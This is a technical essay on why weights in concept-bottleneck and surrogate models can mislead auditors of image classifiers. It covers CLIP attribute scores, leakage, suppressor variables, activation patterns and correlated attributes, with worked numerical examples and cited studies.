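*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* offers a partial solution and applies it to a network that analyses DNA. The method groups similar features into a tree and tests whole groups before their members. The significance threshold for a group is *α* multiplied by the group's share of all features. With *α* = 0.05 and a list of 100 attributes, a group of five such as "trees" and its near-synonyms would need a p-value of at most 0.0025, and a single attribute would need one of at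 most 0.0005. The auditor can then report that something in the group matters even if no single member passes.

The substituted scores also have to come from the right distribution, which nobody knows for real photographs. Teneggi and Sulam estimate it by giving more weight to pictures whose other scores are similar. They set the weighting so that about 2,000 pictures effectively contribute to each estimate. Imagenette has 9,469 training pictures in ten classes, so each estimate draws on about twice as many pictures as a class contains. A substitute "stick" score for a dog may therefore come partly from pictures of churches or petrol pumps. Such substitutes would be too low, and "stick" could look important only because the test had failed to hold "tail" and "paws" fixed.

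Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a test of conditional independence limits false positives for every continuous distribution, it can't detect any dependence more often than it raises false alarms. Penzel and colleagues respond by using three tests that rely on different measures of dependence. *Facing Asymmetry* (2024) also uses three, and finds that the output for "happy" varies significantly with facial symmetry in most of the expression classifiers it examines. When the tests agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of one method, but all of them use the same faces, in which symmetry may vary along with other features. The study therefore also changes the symmetry of synthetic faces directly.

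## Whether a weight describes the named attribute and the audited model

Ruling out chance makes a weight more credible, but it does not show that the weight describes the named attribute or the audited model. An auditor who treats a weight of 3 for trees as a fact about a bike classifier assumes that the weight belongs to that classifier and that the score it multiplies measures trees. Either assumption can be wrong even when the fit is excellent.

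### Labels and predictions

As models A and B illustrated earlier, a surrogate fitted to the correct labels gives "trees" the same weight whichever classifier is being audited, because the calculation never uses the classifier's output. The weight would be the same even for a classifier that picks a class at random.

Teneggi and Sulam put the problem in terms of hypotheses. If *Y* is the correct label, *Z*<sub>j</sub> the score for attribute *j* and *Z*<sub>−j</sub> the scores for all the others, then fitting a linear layer to the labels amounts to testing

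*Y* ⊥ *Z*<sub>j</sub> | *Z*<sub>−j</sub>,

on the assumption that the relationship is linear. The symbols mean that the attribute adds no information about the label once the other scores are known. An audit needs the same statement with the model's prediction, *Ŷ*, in place of *Y*.

The obvious solution is to fit the surrogate to the classifier's outputs. For the classifier that guesses, the surrogate's weights would then be near zero, and the auditor could check how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the audited model on new pictures.

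Fitting the surrogate to the classes the classifier chooses, instead of to the labels, changes little if the classifier is accurate. A classifier that gets 95 of 100 pictures right differs from the labels on only five. On training pictures that a network has learned perfectly, its choices match the labels, so the surrogate would get the same weights either way. Fitting to the numerical class scores is better because they vary among pictures of the same class.

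The surrogate is a linear approximation of a classifier that may not be linear. For example, a classifier might output 1 for "mountain bike" if it detects wheels or trees, and 0 if it detects neither. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares to equal numbers of all four combinations gives each attribute a weight of 0.5. But removing the trees from behind a bike changes the output by 0, and adding trees to an empty scene changes it by 1. The weight for trees is the average of these two effects, so it doesn't match the effect in either scene.

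Bender and colleagues fit their surrogate to a classifier's outputs, but only about a quarter of the flips it predicted for water jets occurred, perhaps partly because of the image decoder.

### A shared encoder

One argument for using a surrogate is that it often shares an image encoder with the audited model. Tian and colleagues adapt CLIP and fit their bottleneck to CLIP's scores, so both models use the same vector for each picture. If some direction in that space separates bikes among trees from other pictures, training may lead both models to use it. A high weight in the surrogate is then some evidence about the audited model.

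Models that share an encoder receive the same information but may use it differently, so how much evidence a weight in one model gives about the audited model depends on what each does with the encoder's feature vector. Wong and colleagues compared sparse and dense layers that drew on the same features and found that the two did not always respond alike to the same edits.

The gap disappears when the auditor uses the weights of the layer that makes the decision, as Păduraru and colleagues do. They also report that the dependencies they found persist when all of CLIP is retrained, which supports extending the finding beyond that layer. This still needs to be tested for each model, as their peafowl pictures showed. Even the layer's own weights are informative about "trees" only if the number they multiply measures trees.

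### A fireboat in dry dock

CLIP learned from pictures paired with texts, and texts that mention the sea often accompany pictures of boats. Its vector for "sea" may therefore lie close to its vectors for boats, whether or not there is water around them. Here are invented scores for three pictures and a layer that gives "sea" a weight of 4 for "fireboat":

| Picture | Score for "sea" | Contribution to "fireboat" |
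|---|---|---|
| fireboat at sea | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| fireboat in dry dock | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| fire engine on a street | 0.20 | 0.8 |

Removing the water lowers the class score by only 0.2, and replacing the boat with a fire engine lowers it by another 1.8. The high weight does belong to the classifier, but it mostly reflects the boat. The high weights that Tian and colleagues report for "sea" and "lake" could come from water, boats or both.

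Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP makes this kind of mistake. They chose parts that belong to one class and not to another, such as beaks, arches and tails. They then compared the average CLIP score for the part in three groups of pictures:

| Dataset | Right class, part present | Right class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Failure rate |
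|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the pictures without the part scored higher than the pictures with it. A score unrelated to the part's presence would fail about half the time, as the score for birds did. The scores changed far more with the class than with the part. These results are about parts of objects, and CLIP may detect a whole sea more reliably than a beak, but they show that a high score does not prove the named thing is in the picture.

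The confusion is worse if the text contains the class name. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular method that compares a picture with phrases such as "strawberry, which is red". A language model writes the descriptions from the class name alone. Accuracy on ImageNet was 59.5% with the class name and description together, 15.5% with the description alone, and 55.3% with the class name alone, so most of the accuracy came from the class name. Descriptions written this way can also be wrong for the pictures being classified. In a version of ImageNet made of sketches, every strawberry is a colourless line drawing, so "red" makes each one a worse match.

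CLIP may still be able to detect attributes. When Gare and colleagues kept the five descriptions from the same pool that scored highest on each class's training pictures, accuracy without class names rose to 19.4%. A larger pool gave 23.8%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. But this method favours text that scores high on pictures of the class for any reason. It would select "sea" for fireboats even if the score came mainly from their hulls. The scores also overlap in what they measure, so an object that scores high for "ripe" tends to score high for "red".

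### Keeping the scenery out of the layer

*Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a bottleneck may recognise a tiger by the jungle, or a dish by its smell. A photograph can't show a smell, so if the score for "smell" is useful, it must be measuring something else.

They trace the problem to pooling the attributes of all classes in one list and allowing each class to have a weight on any of them. In their design, a language model describes each class under fixed headings such as colour, shape and texture, and a class's score depends only on how well the picture matches that class's own descriptions. Matching "dark grey" under colour can raise the score for sooty albatross, but the ocean behind the bird can't, because the descriptions have no entry for it.

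This prevents the layer from giving "jungle" a weight for "tiger", provided that the language model keeps scenery out of the descriptions. But a jungle background can still raise the score for "orange fur with black stripes" if CLIP links the two. The classifier can then depend on the jungle, but an auditor would find no high weights on scenery because the weighted attributes describe only parts of the tiger.

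### Five hundred random words

The most direct evidence that an attribute's name may not matter comes from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They built bottlenecks for CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, using either attributes written by GPT-3 or strings of one to five random English words. With 512 entries, the random strings classified the birds as well as the GPT-3 attributes did. The result was similar with 256 entries, but with 64 the random strings did much worse.

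Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP maps random texts to nearly perpendicular vectors. The version of CLIP they used represents a picture as a vector of 512 numbers, and measuring that vector along 512 perpendicular directions loses no information.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a picture's vector is (*x*, *y*), where *x* measures how much the picture resembles a fireboat. Let "teapot" have the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "Tuesday" the vector (0.8, −0.6). The attribute scores are then

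teapot = 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* and Tuesday = 0.8*x* − 0.6*y*,

and a linear layer can recover *x* exactly:

0.6 × teapot + 0.8 × Tuesday = 0.36*x* + 0.48*y* + 0.64*x* − 0.48*y* = *x*.

"Tuesday" gets the largest weight for "fireboat", although a picture can't show a day of the week. The layer uses both scores and is as accurate as one that uses *x* directly. But neither weight means anything on its own, because each word's score partly cancels what the other adds. Any 512 directions will work, perpendicular or not, if none of them is a linear combination of the others, though nearly parallel ones make the fit less stable.

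When there are more attributes than dimensions, the data no longer determine a single set of weights. Yan and colleagues mention an earlier bottleneck with 10,000 attributes for the same birds. If all 10,000 scores come from a vector of 512 numbers, there are at least 9,488 independent ways to change the weights without changing any prediction. The weights the auditor sees then depend on the starting values and the penalty used in training.

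The choice of attributes matters more when the list is short, because 64 random directions miss much of the picture's vector. Yan and colleagues searched for useful attributes and reached 60.3% accuracy on the 200 species with only 32 attributes. This is evidence that the chosen texts point in informative directions, but it doesn't show that each text's score tracks the feature the text describes.

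### Horse detectors that never saw a horse

Some audits learn the direction for an attribute from labelled pictures instead of taking it from a text. They train a linear probe on a network's internal activity, as TCAV does. The probe may be accurate on new pictures without having found the attribute.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this assumption by building probes that were wrong on purpose. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 other pictures without horses that the probe wrongly classified as showing one. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary pictures without horses, so none of its training pictures contained a horse.

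They did this for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50 and tested both probes on new pictures, half of which showed the object. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately wrong ones 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

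Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy can therefore come from features that accompany the object. These features may include more than scenery. If a false alarm for "horse" is a cow, for example, the second probe could learn about legs and hide as well as grass. But images generated to activate the ordinary probes show that scenery does matter. The images for "car" contained stretches of road, and those for "boat" contained more water than the images for probes trained to match the object's outline. Many "building" probes responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

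The exact percentages don't apply to CLIP's text vectors, which weren't fitted to 100 labelled pictures, but high accuracy can still mislead. A score for "sea" could separate seascapes from other photographs very well by responding to boats, beaches and a flat horizon. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) similarly argues that a probe trained on a text model's internal activity will rarely avoid features that merely correlate with its target.

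### Information that leaks through a score

A score can respond to the right attribute and still contain information that the attribute's name does not describe. Suppose every picture in a collection shows the sea, so the presence of sea does not distinguish the classes. If fireboats score between 0.70 and 0.75 for "sea" and ferries between 0.60 and 0.65, a linear layer can separate them perfectly by giving "sea" a large weight and adjusting the bias.

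This is called leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it by comparing a learned score with the attribute's true value. In one form, the score carries more information about the class than the true value does:

*I*(score of *j*; class) > *I*(true value of *j*; class),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the other form, the score carries too much information about other attributes. In one of their examples, the class is positive if either of two attributes is present. When training put little emphasis on getting the attributes right, the score for the first attribute came to resemble the class label more than the attribute itself.

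Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, looked for leakage in bottlenecks that learn from vision-language models. They ranked the attributes from weakest to strongest by how well their true values correlate with the class. Then they trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first few attributes and another on the bottleneck's scores for the same attributes, and repeated this as they added attributes from the ranking. If the scores of nearly irrelevant attributes predict the class better than their true values can, the scores must contain information about the class beyond those values.

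In one task, a bottleneck trained on CLIP's scores identified almost perfectly whether a computer-drawn scene contained a red pill, with an F1 score of 0.96. Its leakage was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its attribute accuracy was only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for a bottleneck trained on correct annotations. Attribute accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, which is normally 0.5 for guessing, so the difference between the two bottlenecks is easier to interpret than the 0.31 itself. On CUB, the same method named species almost as well as the annotated bottleneck, with poor attribute accuracy but almost no measured leakage. Good class predictions are therefore weak evidence that the attribute scores behind them are accurate, regardless of the measured leakage.

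One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to reduce each score to yes or no before it reaches the linear layer. In the ferry example, the layer would then receive "yes" for "sea" on every picture and could not use that attribute. But this also discards useful detail. *Aperture* (2026), which classifies satellite images, asks a multimodal language model whether something like a thin flare stack is visible, instead of measuring CLIP similarity. Plain yes-or-no answers performed worse because they produced many ties and treated weak and strong evidence alike, so *Aperture* computes a continuous score from the strength of the model's "yes" and "no". This score may well be better than CLIP's, but it also restores the small differences through which information can leak.

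A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both forms of leakage in four kinds of bottleneck model, and one kind scored almost zero on both. That kind predicts the class from the image instead of from its attributes, so the attributes did not need to carry extra information, and explanations based on them could be irrelevant to the model's decisions.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage does not always spoil an explanation. Attribute lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model confined to the listed attributes will be inaccurate. With only 22 annotated attributes for CUB, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units was 73.3% accurate.

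Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the model without leakage. The high overlap depended on a training step that fills in the correct attribute values and penalises the model if it still gets the species wrong. Without that step, the overlap fell to 2.01.

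So leakage need not distort the weights on named attributes, as long as unnamed units can carry the extra information. This offers little reassurance about an audit based on CLIP, because such a bottleneck usually has no unnamed units and the auditor has no correct attribute values to fill in. The experiment also compares one bottleneck with another, so it doesn't show that either would reveal how a separate classifier decides.

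### Checking a score before using its weight

The simplest check is to compare scores for pictures of the same class with and without the attribute. For "sea", an auditor could label 50 photographs of fireboats on the water and 50 of fireboats in dry dock or on trailers. The results of Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that comparing fireboats with fire engines instead would make the score look much better at detecting the sea than it is.

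Where annotations already exist, the auditor can use them to choose a scorer. Debole and colleagues measured precision (how often a reported attribute is present) and recall (how often a present attribute is reported). On the CUB bird photos, CLIP had an average precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.58. Grounding DINO, which has to locate an object to report it, had 0.97 and 0.90, but its precision was only 0.18 on the computer-drawn scenes. A scorer that works for birds therefore needs to be checked again for other kinds of images.

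Localization shows where in the picture a score comes from. Kazmierczak and colleagues split CLIP's score into contributions from small patches of the picture, plus a remainder, and separate the patches that show the attribute from those that only suggest it. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) does a similar check for the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and reports that the response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the right region 96.7% of the time. For "sea", a strong response to the hull of a boat in the dry-dock photographs would show that the score measures more than water. Those photographs are a better test than seascapes, where a heatmap would be expected to highlight water.

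As a control for the whole list, the auditor replaces the attributes with the same number of random strings, refits the layer and compares the accuracy. If the accuracy barely changes, it is no evidence that the original attribute names mean anything. The random strings also show how large a weight a meaningless name can get. If "sea" has a weight of 4 for "fireboat" and one in ten random strings gets a weight at least as large, the size of the weight is a poor reason to suspect that the model relies on the sea.

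## How an attribute unrelated to the class can receive a high weight

An attribute that carries no information about the class can still get a high weight, even if every score measures exactly the attribute it is named after and the sample is too large for chance to matter. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the weight of "trees" depends partly on the flaws in the other scores as predictors of the class.

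### Branches in front of a wheel

A classifier might have to tell mountain bikes from tricycles by the size of their wheels. A mountain bike has 0.9 units of wheel and a tricycle has 0.6. In half of the pictures of each class, branches in front of the vehicle hide 0.3 units of wheel, and the pictures contain no other trees. The score for "wheels" is the amount of visible wheel, and the score for "trees" is the area of the branches.

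| Picture | Wheels | Trees | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain bike, no branches | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| mountain bike behind branches | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| tricycle, no branches | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| tricycle behind branches | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A partly hidden mountain bike gets the same wheels score as a tricycle in full view, so the wheels score alone can give at most 75% accuracy. The trees score alone can't separate the classes, because branches are equally common in both. But adding the two scores and using a cut-off of 0.75 classifies every image correctly.

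The weights follow from a line of algebra. If *s* is the true amount of wheel and *d* is the amount that the branches hide, the scores are *s* − *d* and *d*, and a linear layer computes

*w*<sub>1</sub>(*s* − *d*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*d* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s* + (*w*<sub>2</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub>)*d*.

Since *d* is unrelated to the class, any *d* left in the output only adds error. The best layer removes it by making the two weights equal, and weights of 1 and 1 recover *s* exactly. "Trees" therefore receives the same weight as "wheels", although its correlation with the class is zero. It is a suppressor, an input that receives weight because it cancels noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example in abstract form and suggests that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could act as suppressors in image classification.

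A suppressor can even outweigh the real clue. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two measurements of which only the first differs between the classes. The first has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second 0.04, yet the best linear classifier gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 2 and reaches a correlation of 0.92. For cases of this kind, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the ratio

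*w*<sub>2</sub>/*w*<sub>1</sub> = −*c* · *σ*<sub>1</sub>/*σ*<sub>2</sub>,

where *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two measurements, and *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of that noise. In the 2013 example, *c* is about −0.77 and the first measurement is 2.6 times as noisy as the second, which gives a ratio of 2. With weakly correlated noise of similar size, the suppressor's weight would be small. These examples are artificial, so they prove that a suppressor can get a large weight but not that this is common in photographs.

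Unlike a confounded attribute, a suppressor does not predict the class on its own. Here, the vehicle and the branches both affect how much of the wheel is visible, so branches help identify the vehicle once the amount of visible wheel is known. Among pictures with 0.6 units of visible wheel, all those with branches show mountain bikes and all those without show tricycles.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, treat this as collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once we know their common effect. In their example, a blood glucose reading goes up with diabetes and also with the size of the patient's breakfast. If two patients have the same high reading, the one who ate more is less likely to be diabetic, because the breakfast accounts for part of the reading. A standard importance measure, the Shapley value, therefore makes a large breakfast look like evidence against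 diabetes, even though eating one doesn't protect anyone from the disease.

The same effect can make statistical tests give conflicting results. In the wheel example, "trees" would come out as important in a test like Teneggi and Sulam's, which holds the other attributes fixed. It would come out as irrelevant in a test like Reimers and colleagues', which holds the class fixed, because the output is 0.9 for every mountain bike.

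### Whether the classifier depends on trees

If someone cuts away the branches in front of a mountain bike, the trees score falls from 0.3 to 0 and the wheels score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so the output stays at 0.9. In pictures like those in the training set, trees have no effect on the classifier's answer.

Suppose someone adds branches to the background beside a fully visible tricycle. The trees score rises to 0.3 and the wheels score stays at 0.6, so the output rises to 0.9 and the classifier labels the image a mountain bike.

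Both results are causal facts about the same classifier, but one holds the vehicle fixed while the trees change, and the other holds the visible part of the wheel fixed. An auditor who reports the effect of trees "with everything else held fixed" has to say which of these they mean. They may choose one unintentionally through the way their image editing software removes the trees. If it erases the branches and draws in the missing wheel, the output stays the same. If it fills the gap with grass, the wheels score stays at 0.6, the trees score drops to 0, and the classifier labels the mountain bike a tricycle.

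The weight on "trees" would therefore cause errors in a new collection where the trees stand behind the vehicles. The classifier would mistake every tricycle among trees for a mountain bike, though it made no errors in training. Adding mountain bikes without trees and tricycles with them, the usual remedy for a spurious correlation, would not help because the training set is already balanced. It would instead need pictures in which the trees do not hide any part of the vehicle.

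Other common checks also rate suppressors as important. Shuffling the trees score among the pictures lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a test that measures importance by the loss of accuracy would rate trees as important. Wilming and colleagues prove that such a test also rates the suppressor as important in their two-measurement example, and that the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision also alters the suppressor. For the tricycle in full view, this change adds 0.075 to each score.

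### Turning weights into patterns

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013 is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if there is no linear relationship. For a single output, the result is

*a* = Σ*w* / Var(output),

where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the scores and *w* is the list of weights. Haufe and colleagues call *a* the activation pattern. The weights describe how to extract the signal from the scores, while the pattern describes which scores the signal appears in.

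In the wheel example, *s* and *d* each have a variance of 0.0225. The variance of the wheels score is 0.045, that of the trees score is 0.0225, and their covariance is −0.0225. With both weights equal to 1,

wheels: 0.045 − 0.0225 = 0.0225

trees: −0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.

Dividing by the output variance, also 0.0225, gives a pattern of 1 for wheels and 0 for trees. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, the pattern is also proportional to 1 and 0.

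Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one score and the output, up to a constant, which is why the suppressor disappears. But the pattern has the same weakness as filtering pictures by an attribute. If most bikes in a collection have trees behind them, trees get a positive value even if the classifier ignores them. Most of the background attributes that worry an auditor are associated with the class, and for those the pattern can't show whether the classifier uses them or they only co-occur with the class.

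### Classifiers that are not linear

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to non-linear classifiers, one picture at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear surrogate that imitates the classifier near the chosen picture. One way to get it is LIME, which hides random parts of the picture and fits weights to the resulting changes in the output. PatternLocal then goes back to the training pictures, gives the most weight to those that resemble the chosen one, and computes

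*a*<sub>j</sub> = Cov(*x*<sub>j</sub>, *ỹ*) / (Var(*ỹ*) + *λ*),

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is an input, *ỹ* is the surrogate's output and *λ* is a constant that keeps the estimate stable.

Their worked example has two independent signals, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, and a disturbance *d*. The class depends on whether the signals have the same sign. The inputs are

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *d*, *x*<sub>2</sub> = *s*<sub>2</sub> − *d*, *x*<sub>3</sub> = *d*,

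and the best classifier uses the sign of (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>)(*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>), which equals *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>. Near any given point, the weights of a linear surrogate are proportional to *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>. If *s*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, they are 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so the suppressor *x*<sub>3</sub> weighs three times as much as *x*<sub>1</sub>. The covariance of *x*<sub>3</sub> with the surrogate's output is

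Var(*d*) × (0.5 − 2 + 1.5) = 0,

and PatternLocal gives it no importance.

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs vary about equally in every direction and are almost uncorrelated, so the pattern would nearly equal the weights and the suppressor would again appear important. The result therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the method uses. In a simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, the method gave *x*<sub>3</sub> an average importance close to zero, while LIME and two other methods gave it substantial importance.

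PatternLocal was also tested on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noise. In some versions the noise is smooth, so background pixels share noise with the block pixels and can act as suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two blocks. When the blocks could move and rotate in smooth noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which use no information about the classifier.

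The second benchmark consists of brain scans with artificial lesions, and a network had to classify the lesions as regular or irregular in shape. The table gives the distance between the importance map and the true lesions (lower is better) and the share of importance that fell outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, values above 0.9 | Outside lesions, values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
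| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

When the whole map was scored, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than the edge detector. It had the smallest distance only after Gjølbye and colleagues discarded all but the highest values. Even then, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the classifier's sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one, placed a larger share of its importance inside the lesions on average, though its results varied enormously from scan to scan. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods using the known positions of the lesions, which an auditor would not have, and PatternLocal had the most settings to tune.

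The method also assumes that each input means roughly the same thing in every image, which is true of brain scans but not of the pixels in ordinary photographs. Attribute scores might suit the method better, since "trees" means the same thing in every image, but the experiments used only pixels, patches and compressed versions of the images.

### What "important" means

These benchmarks reflect a dispute about what an explanation should report. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) distinguish two definitions of an important input. Under the first, an input is important if it influences the model's decision, which for a linear model means that its weight is not zero. Under the second, it is important if it is statistically related to the target, which here is the correct class. In the wheel example, both wheels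 and trees are important under the first definition, but only wheels are important under the second.

Wilming and colleagues argue that a statistical relation to the target should be a minimum requirement for calling an attribute important, because of how people read explanations. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker level, and a doctor who sees a high weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

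The argument for the other definition is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. Haufe and colleagues (2026) cite an axiom from the developers of Integrated Gradients: if two inputs differ in one feature and the model gives different predictions, that feature must get some importance. The classifier labels a picture with 0.6 units of visible wheel as a mountain bike or a tricycle depending only on the trees score, so by this axiom an explanation that leaves out trees is wrong. A developer who believed that explanation and deleted the trees score would lower the classifier's accuracy by 25 points.

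The two sides are answering different questions, since the doctor wants to know what is associated with the disease and the developer wants to know which inputs the model needs. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations, and add the case of a regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another input. The regulator would presumably judge these cases very differently, but can't tell them apart from the weight alone.

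Neither definition is enough for an audit of dependencies. An attribute's relation to the target doesn't show whether the network uses it, because a network can learn a chance pattern or ignore a good clue. A nonzero weight in the classifier's own layer doesn't show this either, because changing the attribute in a real scene may have no effect, as in the branches example.

The statistical requirement also excludes too much when it is applied to one attribute at a time. Suppose helmets and baskets each appear in half of all pictures, independently of each other, and a class consists of the pictures that show exactly one of the two. Neither attribute alone is informative about the class, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe raise this objection to measures that consider each input separately. They instead measure how informative one input is when the others are set to chosen values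 by intervention, not just observed. By this measure, breakfast has no importance in the glucose example. But the method requires knowing which variables cause which, and it still describes the target rather than a particular model's output.

### Attributes that overlap

Weights can also mislead when two attributes carry nearly the same information. Suppose "trees" and "forest" always have the same score *t*, and the best layer adds 3*t* to the score for "mountain bike". Many pairs of weights do this equally well:

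| Weight of "trees" | Weight of "forest" | Total effect | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3*t* | 9 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3*t* | 9 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3*t* | 4.5 | 3 |
| 10 | −7 | 3*t* | 149 | 17 |

These rows fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on regularization, the penalty on large weights in training. A penalty on the squared weights is smallest for the even split. A penalty on the absolute values rules out the last row but is equal for the others. If the two scores differ slightly, training with this second penalty will often keep one attribute and drop the other.

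A real regularity can therefore get a low weight when several attributes describe it. If five near-synonyms for trees share a total weight of 3, a penalty on the squared weights would give each 0.6. An auditor who looks only at weights above 2 would miss all five, although removing the trees from a picture would lower the class score as much as if one attribute had the full weight. Adding up the weights of attributes that rise and fall together gives the correct total.

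When there is little or no penalty, overlap can also produce very large weights. The last row equals 3 × trees + 7 × (trees − forest). If the small difference between the two scores helps even slightly to classify the training pictures, the layer may use it, giving "trees" a weight of 10 for reasons that have little to do with trees in general. Refitting the layer on different random halves of the pictures would reveal this, because the weights would change a lot while the predictions would hardly change.

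Overlapping attributes are common. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found 119 pairs of attributes with a correlation of at least 0.6 in the CUB bird photographs, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. In a collection of German traffic signs, an octagonal shape occurs together with the word "stop".

A similar ambiguity can arise when a network learns the attribute scores rather than the class weights. One experiment used generated pictures of simple solids in which a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of triangles) always appeared together or not at all. A network trained on these pictures recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy in new pictures that broke the link, but the icosphere with only 43.1%. It had apparently learned one shape and used it to report both. With a cube and a sphere, it learned both shapes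 poorly, at 66.1% and 78.4%. When the correlation between the torus and the icosphere was weakened to 0.94, accuracy for the icosphere was still only 71.9%. Giving more weight in training to pictures with only one of the two shapes raised this to 80.6%.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) shows that if red fruit is nearly always round, a predictor for "circular fruit" can have a low error while responding only to red fruit. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* finds that leading concept-based models learn unstable representations of their attributes and fail to capture how the attributes are related. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes the learned directions of correlated attributes perpendicular, so that a user can add one attribute to a generated face without adding another. This should help with interventions, but it won't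 necessarily make the weights stable, because scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

### Weights and the scale of scores

The size of an attribute's weight also depends on how much the attribute's score varies. Suppose "sky" has a weight of 10 and a score that ranges only from 0.50 to 0.52, while "wheels" has a weight of 2 and a score that ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Differences in wheels can change the class score by up to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Differences in sky can change it by at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, an eighth as much, even though sky has the larger weight.

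If the auditor first rescales every score to run from 0 to 1, as *CHOQOLATE* does, the same classifier has weights of 0.2 for sky and 1.6 for wheels. The predictions are identical once the bias is adjusted, but the ranking of the two attributes reverses. This rescaling is sensitive to outliers. If a single training picture has a sky score of 0.90, the range of sky scores becomes 0.40 and the rescaled weight becomes 4, although sky matters as little as before in every other picture. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its attribute's score is less sensitive to a single outlier.

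Scale also affects training. A score with half the spread must have twice the weight to have the same effect, which makes a penalty on the squared weight four times as large. The penalty may therefore shrink the weight of a useful attribute only because its score covers a narrow range.

Correcting for scale does not remove suppressors. In the wheel example, multiplying the weights by the standard deviations gives 0.21 for wheels and 0.15 for trees, so trees would still look important. A small spread in the audited pictures also does not guarantee a small effect elsewhere. If the sky score ran from 0.50 to 0.90 in a new collection, it could change the class score by 4 at the original weight of 10.

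## When a dependency counts as spurious and when it does harm

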